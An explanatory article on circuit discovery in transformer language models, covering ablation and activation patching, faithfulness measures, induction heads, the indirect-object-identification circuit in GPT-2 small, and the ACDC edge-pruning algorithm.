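# Circuit discovery in transformer language models: isolating single skills as paths, and what causal mediation adds to attribution

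## Transformers as graphs, and what it means to remove a part

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. A circuit is a small part of a network that, researchers claim, carries out one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and much of it concerns GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers find circuits by removing parts of the network and looking at how the output changes, or by estimating the effect of removal. Both "part" and "removing" can be defined in several ways, and the results depend on which definitions a researcher picks.

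### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one.

In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text, and each layer then adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The layers pass information to one another only through this stream, which does no processing itself.

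Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions, and its work splits into two separable operations. The head first computes a set of weights, the attention pattern, which fixes how much position i takes from each position j at or before it. These weights come from comparing a query vector computed at position i with a key vector computed at each position j. The head then multiplies the vectors at the source positions by two learned matrices, W_V and W_O, which fix what it copies. Its output at position i is

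h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ the attention weight. A head with nearly all its weight on the position just before i, for instance, copies something about the previous token. Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as stacking their results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately and adding up the outputs, which is what entitles a researcher to treat a single head as a part at all.

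The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It works on one position at a time, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplying by a second matrix. Because of the nonlinear step, an MLP's response to the sum of two inputs generally differs from the sum of its responses to each, which makes it hard to divide a model into independent paths. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs and called the omission a major weakness of their work. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A rescaling step called layer normalisation comes before each component.

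### Nodes, edges and paths

Since the residual stream is a sum, the input of any component is the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

with y₀ for the embedding and yᵢ for the output of component i. The equation turns the model into a computational graph. The components are its nodes, and each term inside the bracket is an edge, running from the component that wrote the term to the component that reads it. An edge is therefore a term in a sum, and it can run straight from the first layer to the last. Bhaskar and colleagues also give each head separate query, key and value inputs, so that an edge can affect where a head reads without affecting what it copies. A circuit is a subgraph: some of the edges, and the nodes they join.

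In a graph with three nodes, A is a head in the first layer, B is a head in the second, and C is the model's output. Three edges connect them, from A to B, from B to C, and from A directly to C. Two paths lead from A to C, one direct and one through B. Now suppose a researcher replaces A's output with another vector.

If she replaces A's output at the node, B and C both receive the replacement, and B's own output changes. If she replaces it only on the edge from A to C, C receives the replacement but B still receives A's true output. To remove the path A→B→C, she recomputes B from the replacement and passes that version of B to C, while C still receives A's true output directly. In this three-node graph, that has the same effect as removing the edge from A to B. If a fourth node D also received B's output, removing the edge would change what D receives from B, but removing the path would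 not.

Paths give the finest control, but there are far too many to test them all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they left path-level tests out of their experiments. GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible edges between heads, counting each pair of heads in different layers once. A path from embedding to output can go through any one of the 12 heads in each of the 12 layers or skip the layer, which makes 13¹² (about 23 trillion) paths, excluding those that go through MLPs.

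One of those paths skips every layer and leads directly from the last token's embedding to the output. Because no attention head adds information from earlier tokens, this path can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack".

### Removing a part

Ablating, or loosely "removing", a node or an edge means replacing its output. Later components always receive some vector, even if it is all zeros. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the three most common replacements for a component's output f(x) on input x: zero, the average of f over a dataset, and f(x̃), the component's output on a different input x̃. A fourth method adds random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens and uses the resulting activations.

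*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A researcher might suspect that one attention head contributes to this answer.

| What replaces the head's output | What the test finds out |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Whether the answer survives without any contribution from the head, including a constant one that later components rely on |
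| Its average over many prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in" | Whether the answer needs whatever varies between these prompts; the English and the sentence form stay in place |
| Its value after noise on the embedding of "Colosseum" | Whether the answer needs an intact name there |
| Its value on "The Louvre is in" | Whether the head carries information about which landmark it is |
| Its value on "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Whether the head carries information about the language |

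The last two rows use a counterfactual prompt (many papers call it "corrupted"), which is a changed version of the clean prompt, the one that shows the behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual to a large extent defines the task. The table supports this, since a head that matters when the counterfactual is the Louvre prompt may not matter at all when it is the Italian sentence.

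The inputs used to compute an average also need to be chosen carefully. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An average over such sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to rule out "John", so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

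Few of these researchers favor zero ablation. Wang and colleagues found it noisy, perhaps because later nodes use a component's average output as a fixed offset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the extracted submodel needed more components to keep performing well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Adding noise has problems too. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the MLP layers of a larger GPT-2 that matter for recalling facts. With noise they saw a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping in another landmark's name. They suggest, on evidence they call tentative, that noise puts the model into internal states that real text never produces.

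Heimersheim and Nanda recommend counterfactual prompts in most situations. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching from counterfactual prompts made good scores easy to get and led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave much more complete ones. This is probably because a close counterfactual leaves most of the model's computation unchanged, so a few components can account for the difference. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) offers a compromise, replacing a component's output with a constant chosen by optimisation. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which tries to isolate skills as paths, compared several kinds of ablation and chose to replace outputs with zeros.

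### Noising and denoising

Activation patching replaces activations with values from another prompt, and it can be done in two directions. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and saves its activations. She then runs it on the clean prompt, overwrites one component's output with the saved value, and lets the model compute everything after that point as usual. In denoising, she saves activations from the clean prompt and inserts one of them into a run on the counterfactual prompt.

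*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that noising compares the patched run with the clean run, while denoising compares it with the counterfactual run. If the clean prompt is about the Colosseum and the counterfactual prompt is about the Louvre, noising a head measures how much of the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" disappears, and denoising it measures how much of that lead returns. The two results can differ greatly for the same head.

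### Measuring the output

The most common measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. On the sentences with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other. The measure's main advantage is that it doesn't change when a component raises all names equally. Its main weakness is that, in denoising, damage to the model can look like recovery. On "The Louvre is in" the model strongly favours "Paris", so a patch that merely damages the model will lower "Paris" and look like a partial recovery of "Rome".

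The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after an ablation. If p is the full model's probability for each token and q the ablated model's, it is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the full model gives "Rome" 0.60, "Italy" 0.30 and "Paris" 0.10, and the ablated model gives them 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is unchanged because "Rome" is still six times as likely. But the most likely token is now "Italy", and the KL divergence is 0.25.

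A cruder measure is whether the top token stays the same. Chen and colleagues use it, but Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such measures in exploratory work because they have thresholds. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 2.0 and two heads each contribute 1.2 to that lead. Removing either head leaves "Rome" ahead by 0.8, so each appears to have no effect, even though removing both would put "Paris" ahead.

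### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour remains when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model, C the circuit alone and ∅ the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3.2, then f is 3.2/4.0, or 0.8.

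The baseline affects faithfulness but is easy to overlook. When the ablation inserts counterfactual values everywhere, the fully ablated model answers the counterfactual prompt, so its score on the original question is negative. If that score is −4.0, the same circuit, still scoring 3.2, has a faithfulness of 7.2/8.0, or 0.9. Wang and colleagues subtract no baseline, and report that their circuit of 26 heads comes within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which is 87% of its performance. These differences make figures from different papers hard to compare. Figures can also exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer, because it then does better than the full model.

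A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test keeps whole nodes or only the chosen edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated circuits for a copying task in five models both ways. Keeping every outgoing edge of each node that starts a circuit edge, rather than only the edges the search had selected, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

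A circuit with a high faithfulness score need not be small, since the entire model is perfectly faithful to itself. Its parts need not be indispensable either. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One chain alone is a faithful circuit, but it isn't necessary, because the model still answers correctly without it. Adding an idle head to that chain leaves the circuit faithful but no longer minimal. Their minimality test requires that each node have some set of other circuit nodes after whose removal removing the node as well makes a clear difference. Every head in their circuit passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

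Even a circuit that is faithful and minimal may mix several skills. Chen and colleagues give the prompt "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 small continues with "question". This is partly due to induction, the skill of continuing a sequence that has occurred before, since "question" followed the earlier "a". But the last token "a" alone makes some continuations likely, and the rest of the sentence would favour certain words even if nothing in it were repeated. A circuit has to include whatever is needed from all three effects to reproduce the output, and its faithfulness score doesn't show which part belongs to induction. We therefore need to know how to separate that part from the rest, and whether interventions that measure an effect as it passes through a component can reveal something that gradient-based scores miss.

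## Previous-token and induction behaviour

The induction skill is predicting B after a sequence of the form "A B … A", where A and B can be any two tokens. If each word is one token, this skill makes "Dursley" more likely after "Mrs Dursley … Mrs". The previous-token skill is moving information about a token to the position right after it, so that the vector at "Dursley" encodes that "Mrs" came before it. Induction is visible in the model's output, but researchers have to look for the previous-token skill inside the model because it doesn't make any particular continuation more likely.

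The word "induction" can refer to a behaviour, a head or a mechanism. The behaviour is that the model gives B a higher probability after reading A B … A. An induction head is an attention head that attends to B when the model reads the second A. The mechanism is everything that makes the head attend there, including at least one other head. Papers often switch between these meanings. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses "induction head" both for a circuit of two heads and for the second head in that circuit. The meanings are not interchangeable, because a model can show the behaviour without the head, and the head can contribute to other behaviours.

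### The two-layer mechanism

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose the text is "START A B C A", at positions 0 to 4, and the model should predict B.

With W_Q and W_K as the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, the attention score that position i gives to position j is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

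and the softmax function turns the scores for position i into attention weights. In the first layer, xⱼ holds only the embedding of the token at position j. If e(A) is the embedding of A, a first-layer head at the last position therefore gives B the score e(A)ᵀ W_QK e(B). This expression contains nothing about the token before B. The head could learn that A should generally attend to B, but it can't attend to whatever followed A the last time.

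The mechanism solves this problem with two heads, which we can call "prev" and "ind". The first, a previous-token head in layer one, puts nearly all its attention on the position just before the current one. At position 2 it reads A and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream, which becomes

x₂ = e(B) + W_OV^prev e(A), where W_OV = W_O W_V

The second term works as a tag for the previous token. Every later position gets one too, so C carries the tag "B" and the last A carries the tag "C".

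The second head, the induction head in layer two, computes its key at position 2 from this sum:

k₂ = W_K^ind e(B) + W_K^ind W_OV^prev e(A)

Half of the key thus comes from the earlier head's output. The query at position 4 comes mainly from the second A, so the score that position 4 gives to position 2 includes the term

e(A)ᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev e(A)

This term compares the current token with the token before position 2. If the product of the two middle matrices gives high scores to identical tokens and low scores to different ones, the head attends to B. It then multiplies the vector there by its own output-value matrix, W_OV^ind, which raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because one head's output changes the other's keys.

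An example with invented numbers shows how much the induction head depends on the previous-token head. Suppose that a match adds 6 to the score, that all other scores are 0, and that the induction head adds 5 to a token's logit when it gives that token all its attention. Position 2 then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or 99%, of the attention, and B's logit rises by 4.95. If a researcher replaces the previous-token head's output with zeros and leaves the induction head unchanged, the five scores are equal and each position gets 20% of the attention. The induction head then no longer performs induction, since it raises B's logit by only 1.0 and raises the logit of A, which appears at two positions, by 2.0.

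Information about the first A therefore affects the output in two steps, through the previous-token head and then through the induction head's keys. Information about B takes one step, through the induction head's values. The tag does not need to reach the output because it only directs attention.

This affects which ablations can detect the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which removes what a head contributes to later heads' outputs but keeps its contribution to their attention patterns. In the example above, ablating the previous-token head this way would change nothing.

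### How well the mechanism fits real heads

To check their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help predict such a text, yet the induction heads attended to earlier copies of the token that would come next. The researchers also examined the weights and found that, for every induction head, the matching matrix and the copying matrix had almost only positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. This is good evidence, though not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens.

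In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a replication on similar two-layer models that tested how well simple definitions of the two heads match their behaviour. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact "A B … A" matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered only about 65%. Allowing it to match two tokens in a row, as in "A B C … A B", recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the effect of the induction head's attention unexplained.

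According to Scherlis, the tag doesn't get mixed up with the token it is attached to because the previous-token head writes the tag into a separate part of the vector. The induction head's matching matrix then translates the tag back into the usual form for comparison.

### Recognising the heads by their scores

Identifying the mechanism from the weights is much harder in models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

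Wang and colleagues measured the attention half of this test in GPT-2 small with a simple average. They drew 100 random tokens and repeated the sequence once. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second half to the token 99 positions back, which is the one that followed the same token's first occurrence. Its previous-token score is its average attention to the position just before. To measure copying, a researcher can multiply the head's output by the matrix that produces the logits and look at the logit of the attended token.

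A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that repeats text literally and scores 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German, scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process this second head's output further before it affects the prediction.

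Copying alone is a poor test for induction heads because too many heads copy. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied significantly, though a one-layer model can't have induction heads of this kind. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough by itself to identify them. It relies on a result by Bansal and colleagues (2023), who removed heads starting with those that copied least and saw the model's copying capacity fall almost linearly from the first removals. It also cites Crosbie and Shutova (2025). Prefix matching is probably the better filter for candidates, but it only measures where a head attends, and the head may do something other than predict the token it attends to.

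### The heads in GPT-2 small

Heads in GPT-2 small are identified by layer and head number, both counted from 0. Wang and colleagues found the following heads while studying indirect object identification, where the model must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

| Role | Heads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The two highest previous-token scores on random tokens; they affect the answer through the keys of the induction heads |
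| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Among the five highest induction scores; both also copy on random tokens |
| "Fuzzy" induction | 5.8, 5.9 | They attend to the token after the earlier occurrence, but weakly (5.8) or together with other tokens (5.9) |

Wang and colleagues found the link between the first two rows by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along a chosen route. In a model trained on ordinary text, they patched the route from each earlier head to the keys of the induction heads, at the token after the first "John". Patching heads 4.11 and 2.2 lowered the logit difference most. Elhage and colleagues had already derived the same dependency from the weights of a toy model. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat that analysis of the weights, which they list among the checks they had no time for.

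The list comes from this one study. In another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same behavioural test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. That agrees with layers 5 and 6 of 12, but the individual heads he names are in larger models.

When the model reads the second "John" in these sentences, the induction heads attend to "went", which followed the first. Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the first "John" stands, and so avoid answering with that name, whereas ordinary induction would predict another "went". To test this, they replaced the outputs of the induction heads, and of a few heads that attend directly to the first "John", with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences carried a different position signal, the logit difference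 fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the later heads themselves. When only the repeated name differed, it fell less than 8% as much. A researcher who labelled heads 5.5 and 6.9 from their scores on random tokens would therefore have misjudged their behaviour here, despite identifying their attention pattern correctly.

A different mechanism can also produce the same attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 sometimes finds B by its position. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies that token's position, say 1, to the second A. The induction head then adds one to this number in its query and attends to position 2, whatever token is there. The earlier head changes the induction head's query, and the key needs no tag. Both mechanisms would get the same prefix-matching score. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that act through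 the queries of 5.5 and 6.9 and found no significant effect. But they only tested this on sentences about two people and an object, so the position-based mechanism may still operate elsewhere in GPT-2 small.

### Induction and in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement a model gets from earlier text in its input, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it in 34 models over the course of training by comparing each model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the 500th token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, but one-layer models developed neither the heads nor the increase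 in in-context learning.

Two changes can coincide without one causing the other, so they also intervened. In one experiment they altered the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the one before:

kⱼ′ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own α, and σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing gives a one-layer model the previous-token information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The experiment isolates the keys' dependence on the previous token, so it is more specific evidence than the timing.

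In the other experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed single heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. They consider the result only suggestive for small models with MLPs, because there the effect of removing several heads is no longer the sum of the effects of removing each one. An MLP may depend on two heads but work reasonably well with only one of them, or removing a head may disturb an MLP that never used the head's information.

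They did no ablations on their large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, because of the cost. Their evidence for those models is mainly correlational, and they consider it plausible that other kinds of cooperating heads may form in the same window and together account for more of the improvement. Later summaries can omit this limitation. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* describes the result as showing that ablating induction heads removes most in-context learning, but this has been established only for small models.

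Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, tested larger models on a task with worked examples. The prompt contains four labelled texts, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and a fifth text for the model to label. Literal induction is of little use here because the fifth text is new, so they propose a looser version. The model first summarises each text at the token just before its label, usually a colon. It then copies this summary to the label, as a previous-token head would. At the last colon, it finds labels that carry a similar summary and copies one of them. Heads copied the summary to the label whether or not the label was correct, and they also copied from preceding tokens to later ones outside this format, so the previous-token skill seems to be general rather than specific to this task.

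Cho and colleagues tested how much this route matters by blocking attention between the relevant tokens in Llama 3 8B and averaging the results over six classification datasets.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four examples, nothing blocked | 68.6% |
| Summaries can't reach their labels, in any layer | 65.1% |
| Labels can't reach the last colon, in any layer | 58.3% |
| No examples | 50.7% |

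Examples add 17.9 points to accuracy, and blocking the final copying step removes 10.2 of them. Blocking an equal number of random connections changes almost nothing, so the specific connections matter. The remaining 7.7 points must come through other routes. One route that Cho and colleagues describe leads from colon to colon, because the model has already made a prediction at each earlier colon and can reuse it at later ones.

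Blocking the summaries reduced performance by only 3.4 points, a third as much as blocking the labels. In the strict two-step mechanism, cutting either link should do the same damage. Perhaps the labels help even without their summaries, since they still show which answers are allowed. Cho and colleagues call their circuit dominant. The results support this for the final step, but less so for the step that corresponds to the previous-token head. The experiment blocks connections between tokens in all heads at once, so it can't show that the heads with high induction scores are responsible.

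### When B would follow A anyway

The definition of induction as predicting B after "A B … A" can also fit predictions made by other mechanisms. After "Barack Obama … Barack", the model will probably predict "Obama", but the direct path from the last token to the output can favour that name even without the first mention. In an intermediate case, a single head can learn to attend from "Barack" to any earlier "Obama" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found many such heads in one-layer models, including one that attends from the fragment "R" back to " Ralph" and predicts "alph". A head like this uses the context and attends to B, but it ignores what came before B.

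The three explanations make different predictions once the text varies.

| Text before the prediction | Memorised pair | Single copying head | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack", with no earlier "Obama" | Raises "Obama" | No effect | No effect |
| "President Obama … Barack" | Raises "Obama" | Raises "Obama" | No effect |
| "Barack Obama … Barack" | Raises "Obama" | Raises "Obama" | Raises "Obama" |
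| Random tokens "A B … A" | No effect | No effect | Raises B |

Only the third row fits the pattern "A B … A" with familiar words, and all three explanations give the same prediction there, so a correct prediction on such a text is weak evidence of induction. The last row shows why Olsson and colleagues define induction heads on random tokens.

Induction can also cause mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting "Potter" here while induction heads were forming during training, because they began to predict "Dursley" again.

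Tests with random tokens and misleading repetitions show that a model is capable of induction, but not how much induction contributed to a particular prediction in ordinary text. In a prompt such as "Generate a question with a", a memorised pair and an earlier occurrence may both favour the same word. Separating the two effects requires a matched prompt that keeps the last word and removes the repetition. The difference between the outputs for the two prompts measures only the behaviour. Finding the heads and connections that produce it requires a search through the model's graph.

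## Finding a circuit graph by ablation and pruning

Researchers first searched these graphs by hand, patching one group of connections at a time and studying each component that mattered. Later methods automate the search, either by removing each edge in turn to test its effect or by training a switch for each edge.

### A circuit found by hand

Wang and colleagues found one of the best-known circuits while studying indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name ("Mary" in this example) a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

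A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit of 26 attention heads roughly follows this procedure.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
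| S-inhibition ("S" for the subject, John) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", store that "John" came before |
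| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute much more once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They patched the direct route from each head to the logits, using sentences with three unrelated names as the counterfactual. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. When the researchers multiplied the vector at a name by the output-value matrix of one of these three heads and converted the result to logits, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

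The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They then found the duplicate token and induction heads by patching the routes to the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads by patching the routes to the induction heads' keys.

They also measured what the S-inhibition heads pass on. One signal encodes the name to avoid and another encodes its position. By patching in outputs from sentences where one or both signals had changed, they found that the logit difference is approximately

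2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favours "John" about as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over. The team added the eight strongest backup heads to the circuit and admits that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, but head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies that name. A later section explains why tests that remove one component at a time tend to miss such heads.

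One successful prediction supports the account. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John", the wrong answer, above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

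Other evidence shows that the circuit is incomplete. If it contained everything the model uses for the task, removing any set of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model about equally. This held for random sets and for sets of all the heads that share a role. But a search for the sets that did worst on this test found some where the circuit's logit difference and the full model's were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit also leaves every MLP in place. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model fail at the task.

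### ACDC: testing every edge

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that most circuit-discovery projects follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to discard the parts that don't matter for the behaviour. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching. Researchers still make the other choices and interpret the resulting graph.

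ACDC runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and save all activations. Start with a graph H that contains every edge of the full model G.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back towards the input. At each node, go through the edges that lead into it, normally starting with those from the latest layers.
3. For each edge, run the model on the clean prompts with counterfactual values on that edge and on all edges deleted so far. Call this smaller graph H′.
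4. Delete the edge permanently if KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ, where KL is the average KL divergence from the full model's output and τ is a threshold set in advance. Otherwise keep it.

The search is greedy: it makes each decision using the current graph and never revisits it. A small invented model shows how this affects the result. An input E feeds two heads, A and B, which both feed the output O, giving four edges. On the clean prompt, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.8. On the counterfactual prompt, both output 0. O adds the two numbers, caps the sum at 1 and multiplies the result by 3 to give the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", the only tokens in the vocabulary.

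The full model gives "Rome" a probability of 95%. The probability is still 95% with A alone, but it is 92% with B alone and 50% with neither. The KL divergences from the full model are 0, 0.01 and 0.50, respectively. Let τ be 0.05.

| Step | B before A | A before B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B→O: KL stays at 0, delete | A→O: KL rises from 0 to 0.01, delete |
| 2 | A→O: KL rises from 0 to 0.50, keep | B→O: KL rises from 0.01 to 0.50, keep |
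| 3 | E→B: KL stays at 0, delete | E→A: KL stays at 0.01, delete |
| 4 | E→A: KL rises from 0 to 0.50, keep | E→B: KL rises from 0.01 to 0.50, keep |
| Circuit | E→A→O | E→B→O |

The two circuits share no edges, although the model, the prompts and the threshold are the same. Each approximates the output well, but neither shows that the model has two routes to the answer. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a toy transformer where either of two heads is enough to activate an MLP: ACDC kept one head and deleted the other. The order of the heads also mattered in one of their experiments on a trained model.

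Another difficulty is that the threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. In the example above, a hundred deletions that each add 0.01 to the KL divergence would all pass, but together they would add 1.0.

### How well ACDC does, and what it costs

On IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. With a threshold of 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, and the resulting circuit included the negative name movers but also heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that aren't in the hand-made circuit. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because deleting them improves that measure.

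ACDC did well on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and covered all five component types in the known circuit. But Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand are imperfect standards, since they probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones. Results also varied considerably with the choice of measure and counterfactual.

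Conmy and colleagues tested induction in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, which has 305 edges. The prompts were 40 passages of web text, each 300 tokens long, with sequences of the form "A B … A B". They measured the KL divergence only where the model predicts the second B. At a threshold of 0.5623, ACDC kept the previous-token head 0.0 and the induction heads 1.5 and 1.6, which other researchers had already identified in this model. The order of the heads mattered in this experiment, and they got better results by going through each layer's heads in increasing order, the reverse of their usual practice.

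The compute needed for a full search depends on the number of edges, because testing each edge takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) per prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Of these, 28,512 connect one head to another, since each of the 9,504 possible pairs counts three times. The rest involve the embedding, the MLPs or the model's output, or connect a head's own queries, keys and values to its output. With 200 prompts, a full search therefore takes about 6.6 million forward passes, plus a few hundred to prepare the clean and counterfactual values.

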